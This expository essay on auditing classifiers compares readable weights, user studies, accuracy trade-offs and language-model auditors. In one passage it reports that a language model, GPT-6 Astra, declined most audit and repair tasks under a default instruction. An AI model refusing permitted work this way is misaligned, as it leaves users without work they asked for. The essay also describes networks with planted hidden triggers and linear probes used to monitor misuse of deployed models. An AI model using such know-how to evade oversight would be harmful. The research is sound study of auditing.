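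Two further experiments suggest that participants overlooked the odd number of bathrooms. In one, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they saw a model, and visible weights then did no harm. In the other, half of the 800 participants saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people less likely to correct the model if they saw no warning. The warning improved estimates and eliminated this effect.

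The weights did help the researchers, who were looking for apartments that would make the model fail. They could tell what to try from the weight of $350,000 per bathroom, and they say this would have been harder with a black-box model. An auditor's task is more like the researchers' than like that of the participants, who were trying to get prices right.

### "Posting" and "Chicago"

The best-known success involves a non-linear classifier. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a support vector machine to distinguish messages in a newsgroup about Christianity from messages in one about atheism. Its features were single words, but it combined them non-linearly, so it had no list of word weights. The researchers used LIME to produce a short list of weighted words for one message at a time.

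The classifier was right about 94% of the test messages. But the words LIME listed included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. The test messages had the same kind of headers, so the accuracy figure didn't reveal the fault. Removing the headers wasn't enough, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

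A linear classifier trained on these messages would probably have given "Posting" a large weight, which a reader could find without LIME. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) repeated the exercise with naive Bayes, which is linear, and got 91% of test messages right. The paper reports that the listed words looked sensible for some messages and arbitrary for others. In a second test, on newsgroups about electronics and cryptography, it describes "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" as relevant words that make the model seem credible. But "sternlight" looks like a surname and "netcom" like an internet provider, so the classifier may have been recognising a frequent poster, the fault Ribeiro and colleagues had warned about.

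A word can also look arbitrary but reflect a real pattern. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) trained a linear classifier to detect fake hotel reviews, using 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 by online workers who had only imagined a stay. The classifier got 86.3% of new reviews right. The word "Chicago" pushed its prediction toward fake, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of particular places.

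Lai and colleagues ran three experiments, with 480 Mechanical Turk workers in each, and every worker judged whether 20 reviews were fake. In the first experiment, five of the six groups of 80 trained before they started. Some read rules about how fake reviews differ from real ones, some studied ten reviews with the most influential words coloured by the sign of their weight, and some did both. The trained groups got about 60% right. All five did better than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Of the people who had both rules and examples, 90% called the training useful, although their group did not do significantly better than the untrained one.

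In the second experiment, everyone trained, and most groups also had help while judging the reviews. Highlighting the ten most influential words in a single colour made no significant difference. Marking them red for fake and green for genuine raised accuracy to about 70%. Also telling people the classifier's verdict didn't significantly improve on this. Only 26 of the 320 people who saw red and green words did better than the classifier on their 20 reviews.

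The third experiment is good evidence for linear models. BERT, a neural network, had an accuracy of 90.9%, higher than the linear classifier's, but people did better with words highlighted according to the linear weights than according to BERT.

These experiments measured whether weights help people spot fake reviews, not whether they help people spot faults in a classifier. Lai and colleagues' interviews with 16 graduate engineering students are more relevant to an audit. All 12 students who had studied example reviews were puzzled about why certain words counted as fake or genuine, and they made up explanations to help them remember the words. One student could find no "rhyme or reason" in the words.

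A reader who doesn't know why "Chicago" has its weight can't tell where the classifier will go wrong. For example, a genuine guest reviewing a New York hotel might mention Chicago as a comparison, and the classifier would count the word as a sign of a fake. But reporting every odd word as a fault will raise false alarms, since "Chicago" helped the classifier on the hotels in the data.

Lai and colleagues suggest letting readers add or remove words and watch the prediction change. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) let users see and correct the word weights of a text classifier. An outside reviewer can't correct the operator's filter, but she can change a weight in her own copy and see which decisions change.

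### Language models with and without a calculator

In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested language models as auditors of small neural networks. The networks predicted whether simulated patients with bleeding around the brain would die within a month. The researchers had planted an unusual relationship in most of the networks, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. They asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, to explain what each network computed.

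Astra either read the weights in its prompt or used a tool that ran code. The tool had access to either the weights or only a function that returned the network's predictions. In a separate audit, the training labels missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took patients home to die. The network trained on these labels predicted odds of death for this group that were about a fifth of those from a network trained on correct labels. Astra had to find the group, and it also audited the network trained on correct labels.

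| What Astra had | Planted relationship found | False alarms where nothing was planted | Group with missing deaths found | False alarms with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt | 25 of 30 runs | 0 of 12 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Calculator with the weights | 27 of 27 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Calculator with predictions only | 12 of 12 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Without a calculator, Astra found the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, but in only 8 of 12 on networks with 3,457. With a calculator, it succeeded on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and access to the weights made no measurable difference. The samples are small, so even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%.

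The wording of the request also mattered. The audit figures in the table come from runs in which Astra was told to settle open questions itself and carry on. With a one-sentence default instruction, it declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, arguing, for example, that nobody can say whether a group's risk is too low without a standard of comparison. When Liu and Yang stated a standard in the prompt but gave no calculator, five of six runs falsely flagged the network with correct labels.

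Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, gave Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic language model, weights to read without tools. The main set had 21 networks that classified radiotherapy requests as ready for automated planning or needing a specialist. The prompt contained the four rules the networks should follow. Twelve networks did not apply one of the rules, three applied a wrong threshold, and three had a hidden trigger that let certain requests through if the treated volume fell within a narrow range. The other three had no faults.

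Opus named the broken rule in all 15 networks with an ignored rule or a wrong threshold, but found only one of the three triggers. It did much worse on the five healthy networks, two of which came from a pilot. It cleared two of the five without being pressed for an answer, and a third only tentatively after running out of time. It reported a nonexistent fault in the fourth and proposed a repair that would have made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. A safety filter interrupted many of these audits, so the result for healthy networks may be somewhat too pessimistic. Nusrat and Nusrat consider that result the most important one for approving a model, because an auditor has to be able to say that nothing is wrong.

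Opus also tested some networks without seeing their weights, by sending up to 150 requests to each. In two to three minutes per network, it detected an example of each ignored rule and the wrong threshold, cleared a healthy network and found one of three triggers. Liu and Yang describe this as worse than reading the weights, but it was worse mainly in the detail of the faults described. Further tests fully confirmed 5 of the 11 faults that Opus described after sending requests, compared with 32 of the 38 that it and other language models described after reading weights.

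Ordinary programs detected faults at least as well. A program that applied the four rules tested all 21 networks in 0.4 seconds and separated the faulty ones from the healthy ones. In Liu and Yang's audit, a script that could only query the network found the group with missing deaths in under a second, although it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65.

### What carries over to linear classifiers

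These networks pass their inputs through hidden layers, where a feature's effect can depend on all the others. A linear classifier has no hidden layers, which removes part of the difficulty. When Astra couldn't finish a calculation without tools, it approximated the network with a linear formula that was accurate only near one typical patient. For a linear classifier, such a formula is exact for every case. A language model can read the direct effect of "Eastside" from the list, but it would still need a calculator to add up how much 200 minor words contribute to a gap between groups.

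The finding that predictions were as useful as weights should also apply here, since a reviewer can recover a linear classifier's weights from exact scores. But Liu and Yang told Astra what the inputs were, and the calculator returned precise values. A reviewer who can only query the bicycle filter may get neither the list of words nor the scores.

Astra's method for finding the missing deaths would not work on a logistic regression trained on the same labels. With the calculator, Astra fitted a model in which each feature contributes separately to the score, then looked for groups whose predicted risk departed from that model. A logistic regression would have no such departures, because its features always contribute separately. The missing deaths would instead shift its weights for sex, farming and age, and a reader might mistake those shifts for ordinary differences in risk. Finding this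 fault would require checking the labels.

Most of the faults in the radiotherapy networks would be easier to find in a linear classifier. An ignored input would have a weight near zero, which a reader would notice if she knew the input should matter. A trigger that works only within a narrow range of volumes would need its own feature, which would appear in the feature list.

### When a reader finds the fault

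Suspecting a particular fault helps reviewers a great deal. The red warning showed participants where to look, and the researchers designed the unusual apartments to break the model. Nusrat and Nusrat found the 12 ignored rules by averaging the size of the first-layer weights on each rule's inputs, and they found the wrong thresholds with another simple statistic. They chose both statistics knowing what kinds of fault they had planted. Liu and Yang also knew what form the missing deaths took when they wrote their script.

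Suspecting a particular fault can also mislead an auditor. In the radiotherapy study, all four false claims concerned the same rule, about how much of the jawbone lies inside the treated area. All three times Opus had to guess which rule was most likely to fail, without seeing any weights or testing the network, it chose that one. It seems to have fallen back on this guess when it couldn't finish an audit. Finding an expected fault can also distract an auditor from others. The four faulty pilot networks wrongly sent to automated planning about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure. Opus found the planted fault in each network but missed this one.

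The number of weights matters less if a single one reveals the fault. Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that anyone can follow a prediction that depends on hundreds or thousands of features, even if every weight is visible. "Posting" would still stand out in a long list. Opus took only 4.5 to 7 minutes on networks with up to 4,801 parameters, less than on smaller networks with the same fault, because the fault was visible in individual units. Nusrat and Nusrat didn't test faults spread over several units, the closest equivalent to a bias spread over 200 words in the bicycle filter.

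Professional auditors might do better than the human participants in these studies. Lai and colleagues kept their online sessions to about 30 minutes, while an auditor can take days and run her own calculations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that data scientists or experts in the field might behave differently from the laypeople they recruited. But Lai and colleagues found no consistent differences by education, so general schooling may not be enough.

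An oversight body could test its reviewers by giving them a mix of sound filters and filters with planted faults, without saying which are which. It should count false alarms as well as missed faults. It could also have reviewers judge a few sample messages before seeing any weights, since people who estimated the apartment prices first were not misled by the visible weights.

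## What readable weights cost in accuracy

A reviewer who reads the bicycle filter's weights correctly still can't tell from them how accurate it is. The weights determine which messages the filter flags, but measuring its accuracy also requires messages reliably labeled as advertising stolen bicycles or not. Even with those labels, a useless filter can have high accuracy. If 5% of messages advertise stolen bicycles, an operator can set the threshold at 1 and get 95% accuracy from a filter that flags nothing.

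High accuracy on test cases also doesn't show that a classifier learned the intended target, as the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" illustrated. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, which was correct for the data because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needs urgent care, patients with asthma would get less treatment and the prediction would stop being true. The test results would not reveal this problem, but a doctor might notice the negative weight on asthma in a linear model.

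Readable weights can therefore reveal faults that accuracy figures miss. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy an operator has to give up for them.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data, whose features already have a natural meaning, such as age or the number of late payments. The household records behind the French benefits score are of this kind. She writes that logistic regression and short lists of rules often do about as well on such data as neural networks and other complex models. She excludes raw data such as pixels and sound recordings, where the choice of algorithm matters a great deal.

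Some of her evidence comes from her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and reprocessing it. The most accurate models they found had few features, all of them meaningful. She also cites a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, which told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Readable models predicted credit defaults as well as the black boxes did, and one of them won a prize.

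Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a secret score with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. She compares it with a model that predicts an arrest in three cases: a man aged 18 to 20, a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. On data from one Florida county, the two models had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. She adds that longer questionnaires are more prone to typing mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the inputs, about 73% of forms with 130 inputs will contain at least one error.

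The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy than it looks. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. So the comparison mainly shows that keeping a score secret doesn't make it more accurate.

Rudin also argues from model multiplicity that we can generally expect accurate readable models to exist. The larger the set of almost equally good models, the more likely it is to include a simple one. However, only a search can establish that such a model exists for a particular task.

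The linear models Rudin favours are scoring systems, which give whole-number weights to a handful of features. One uses five yes-or-no features about age and earlier arrests to predict arrest within three years of release. Four add a point, and one, being 40 or older, subtracts a point. A total of 1 means a 50% risk and a total of 2 means 73%, so this is a logistic regression with an intercept of −1. Rudin says rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression tends to make it inaccurate. Her group's program instead searches directly for the best whole-number weights. This is computationally hard but takes minutes for a moderate number of features.

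Rudin proposes that the law forbid black boxes in some high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require an operator who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker version seems more useful to an outside reviewer, who could then see how much accuracy the operator gained by using the black box. The reviewer would still need to check that the operator had tried hard to build an accurate readable model.

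### When simple models cost the overseer more

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, treat the problem as a game between an overseer and an operator who want different things. The operator builds a model to predict an outcome. The overseer can set rules, but she can take in only a few numbers about the model. She therefore has two options:

- She can allow only linear models with a few features. She then understands the whole model and can dictate every weight.
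- She can allow any model and audit a summary of it, namely a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few features. She dictates the weights in the summary, and the operator chooses everything the summary leaves out.

If the two sides agree on the right prediction for every person but care about different groups of people, simple models are never better, because a flexible model can be right about everyone. The other case is that they disagree about the predictions themselves. Let f be the most accurate prediction, which the operator wants, and g the prediction the overseer would prefer. Auditing a complex model is then better for the overseer if

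$$\min_{\beta}\ E\big[(f - g - x'\beta)^2\big] \;<\; \min_{\gamma}\ E\big[(g - z'\gamma)^2\big]$$

where x contains the features in the audit summary and z those in the simple model. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the audit can't correct. The right side is the part of the overseer's preferred prediction that a simple model can't express.

One of their illustrations is a company whose hiring manager scores applicants by whether they have a degree and whether their CV has a gap. Suppose half the applicants have a degree, 30% have a gap, and the two are independent. Both sides want a weight of +0.4 on the degree. The manager wants −0.6 on the gap, while the company prefers −0.4 because gaps are more common among women. If the company can take in only one feature, its options are:

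| Policy | Average squared distance from the company's preferred score |
|---|---|
| Allow only the degree as a feature | 0.4² × 0.21 = 0.034 |
| Allow both, audit the weight on the degree | 0.2² × 0.21 = 0.008 |
| Allow both, audit the weight on the gap | 0 |

The 0.21 is the variance of the gap feature, 0.3 × 0.7. If the manager wanted a weight of −1.0 on the gap, auditing the degree would leave a distance of 0.076, and the company would do better to ban the gap feature. Auditing the gap would still leave a distance of zero. Blattner and colleagues conclude that an audit should target the features most closely related to the disagreement. Many explanation tools instead summarise a model's average behaviour.

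The test used about 300,000 credit files of Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender predicts repayment from 518 variables. The regulator also wants similar average predictions for minority and majority applicants. The simple models are linear regressions on five variables, and the complex ones are boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

| Lender's model | Average squared error | Gap in approval rates |
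|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 0.093 | 4.6 points |
| Simple | 0.110 | 1.8 points |
| Complex, audited on the five variables that best predict repayment | 0.103 | 0.9 points |
| Complex, audited on the five variables that best predict minority status | 0.103 | 0.0 points |

Predicting the average repayment rate for everyone would give an error of about 0.130. The audited complex models were more accurate and more equal than the simple one. They also did better than the simple model the regulator would have chosen, which had an error of 0.114 and a gap of 1.0 points. In a second test, where the regulator worried about a recession, audited complex models again did better for her. But the recession was artificial, because Blattner and colleagues assumed that everyone in a group of rejected applicants would default in it.

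These results challenge Rudin less directly than they appear to, because the simple models differ from the complex ones both in being linear and in having five variables instead of 518. A linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.096, so about 85% of the accuracy that the simple model lost came from dropping variables and only 15% from linearity. Given one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted, a logistic regression on all the variables ranked them correctly 86.3% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the boosted trees.

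How much accuracy a readable model loses therefore depends on how much an overseer can handle. If she can consider only five numbers, a readable credit score loses a lot of accuracy. With a computer, she can calculate how much each of 518 weights contributes to the gap between two groups' average scores, and a linear model of that size loses very little accuracy. Blattner and colleagues justify their limit partly by the complexity of the models. Their other reasons, regulators' lack of resources or expertise and legal restrictions on what regulators can demand, can also apply to a linear model.

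The reviewer would still have trouble interpreting the weights of correlated features. One regression in the credit study gives a weight of +9.50 to a variable recording that the balance of a person's most recent premium card is missing, and −9.49 to one recording that the same card's credit line is missing. The two variables have the same correlation with default, and their weights almost cancel.

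### Topics, sentiment and the limits of word lists

Text is harder than credit records because a bag of words discards word order. Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, compared linear classifiers with neural language models on three standard tasks. The linear classifiers used words and pairs of adjacent words. The fine-tuned neural models were trained further on the same 10,000 or so labelled texts, while the prompted model received an instruction but no labelled examples.

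| Task | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression | Fine-tuned DistilBERT (small) | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B (large) | Prompted Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an Amazon review positive? | 88.2% | 88.7% | 93.5% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Which of 4 topics is a news article about? | 89.1% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 93.3% | 89.0% |
| Which of 20 newsgroups does a message come from? | 71.2% | 67.3% | 67.2% | 76.3% | 71.8% |

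Logistic regression made about four times as many mistakes on the reviews as the large fine-tuned model. On the two topic tasks, the better linear classifier was 4 to 5 points behind the fine-tuned model and about level with the prompted model. The gap is probably smaller on topics because many topics have their own vocabulary, while a reviewer's opinion depends on how the words fit together.

Prompted models with up to a trillion parameters did no better on the news articles than the one in the table, but Sada and colleagues tested only models with published weights, not the strongest commercial ones. The Amazon result may overstate the language models' accuracy, because their training data probably included many of the reviews. On a sentiment task that was less likely to be in their training data, naive Bayes got 81.7% right and the prompted model 73.0%.

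The advantage of neural models can shrink on unfamiliar text. *Baszta* (2026) describes a classifier that detects several kinds of unsafe content in Polish. On text like the training data, logistic regression had an average score across categories of 0.868, against 0.911 for a fine-tuned neural model. On a separate dataset, the scores fell to 0.462 and 0.496. An operator who relied on the first test would overestimate either model's score on the second dataset by about 0.4, while choosing the linear model would lower the score by less than 0.05. However, some of the logistic regression's features are strings of three to five characters, and a weight on a fragment of a word is harder to interpret than a weight on a whole word such as "cash".

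Linear classifiers on words do worst when labelled examples are scarce. *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a logistic regression on words beat several fine-tuned models in an earlier study, but adds that such classifiers perform worse with few examples or very unequal class sizes. Prompted models need no labelled examples, and *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that most of them matched or beat a fine-tuned model on sentiment. The fine-tuned models usually did better on topic and genre, where the categories follow specific guidelines.

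An operator can also combine the two kinds of classifier. Sada and colleagues used naive Bayes for the cases it classified with high confidence and sent the rest to the prompted model. For Amazon reviews, sending 43% of the cases to the prompted model raised accuracy to 97.2%. A reviewer could then recompute the other 57% of the decisions from the weights, but she would have no readable rule for the doubtful cases.

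### Questions as features

Another way to recover accuracy is to keep the final weighted sum but replace the words with richer features. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, had a language model write ten yes-or-no questions about the texts and answer them for each text. A logistic regression used the answers as its features. One question for sorting news is whether an article contains sports terms, such as the names of athletes or leagues. Over 15 rounds, the language model received the cases the classifier got wrong and a measure of how much each question helped, and proposed replacements for the weakest questions.

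| Task | Words | First ten questions | Revised questions | Language model asked for the answer directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 80.0% | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotion in a comment (7 classes) | 31.3% | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk | 62.3% | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

The classifiers were trained on only 400 cases per task. Each figure averages three tests of 100 cases, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

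When asked directly about credit risk, the language model classified 77% to 85% of the applicants as risky and did no better than guessing. Anyone could have found this bias by counting the model's predictions for each class, without features or weights, though Butler and colleagues argue that readable features expose this kind of bias.

A weight in this classifier applies to the language model's answer to a question, which may be wrong. In the bicycle filter, a question could ask whether "hot" means stolen, to avoid confusing stolen bicycles with hot pink ones. Suppose this question has a weight of 1.5, and the language model wrongly answers yes for 10% of group A's messages and 2% of group B's, perhaps because A uses more slang. These errors alone would raise A's average score by 0.12 relative to B's, even though the question sounds harmless.

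A reviewer can check for this fairly easily by answering the question herself for a random sample of messages from each group and comparing her answers with the model's. But she can't recompute a feature by hand, so she needs access to the same version of the language model. Some of the credit questions don't require the model because they only involve checking whether a number in the file exceeds a limit, which ordinary code can do exactly.

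### Features from inside a neural network

A linear probe uses a neural network's activations as its features. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a text, and a large language model has thousands of them at every layer. Probes add little computation because the network produces the activations anyway. In January 2026, Google DeepMind reported using probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models, and Anthropic described linear probes in a similar safeguard for Claude.

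Each weight in a probe applies to one activation, which usually has no name. The weights have meaning only in combination, because researchers can mix the activations into a new set of numbers and adjust the weights to match, changing every weight without changing any score.

A reviewer can't prove most of what she could prove about the bicycle filter when the classifier is a probe, which reads a neural network's activations. Any word can influence many activations, so a weight of zero doesn't show that the probe ignores a district name such as "Northgate". The network that computes the activations could also contain a hidden exception for a certain journalist. The reviewer can recompute the final sum, but to learn what the probe detects she has to test it on labelled cases, as she would test any neural network.

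Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to name the features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Researchers read the texts in which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "threats" or "French cooking". A linear classifier can take these features as inputs, so that each weight applies to how active one feature is.

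The label is a guess based on examples, and a reviewer who has the two networks can test it. She should read texts that activate the feature weakly as well as those that activate it most strongly, and check whether it stays inactive in other texts that fit the label. For example, a feature labelled "threats" might respond only to threats in films. Testing one feature this way is manageable, but a classifier with hundreds of features would need a separate test for each.

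So far, sparse autoencoder features don't seem to make classifiers more accurate. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared them with ordinary probes and found that they sometimes did better on individual datasets but had no consistent advantage. An operator might still prefer them for their labels, if the labels are accurate.

### Lipton's objection to linear models

These richer features illustrate Lipton's 2016 argument that linear models aren't strictly more interpretable than neural networks. He notes that people may call a model transparent because a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, because every feature and weight has an intuitive meaning, or because its training procedure is well understood. Linear models always meet the third condition, since training reaches a unique solution. But a person can't work through the calculation in a reasonable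 time if there are very many features, and not every feature and weight has an intuitive meaning if the features are heavily engineered.

Lipton thinks linear models often need features that are hard to understand in order to be accurate. In his work on hospital records, they approached the accuracy of a neural network only when their features were heavily processed. The neural network used nearly raw measurements, which a doctor would recognise. He also warns that intuitive features can have misleading weights. For example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

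A large number of weights is less of a problem for an audit than for a person trying to understand a model unaided. Lipton notes that a decision tree can be huge even though each decision follows a short path through it. Similarly, a bag-of-words filter may have weights for 44,000 words, but scoring a message that contains 30 of them takes only 30 additions. A reviewer can use a computer for checks that involve all 44,000 weights. Those checks can't be run on a neural network, because it has no fixed weight for each word.

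His objection about engineered features is much harder to answer, because every exact check on a linear classifier concerns the features as the code computes them. Proving that a feature has no effect is of little use if nobody knows what it measures. Rudin's work on the electrical grid shows that a model can have both meaningful features and high accuracy, but in that case experts could keep improving the features. An operator that adds a linear last step to a neural network can't claim the same readability, even if it publishes every weight.
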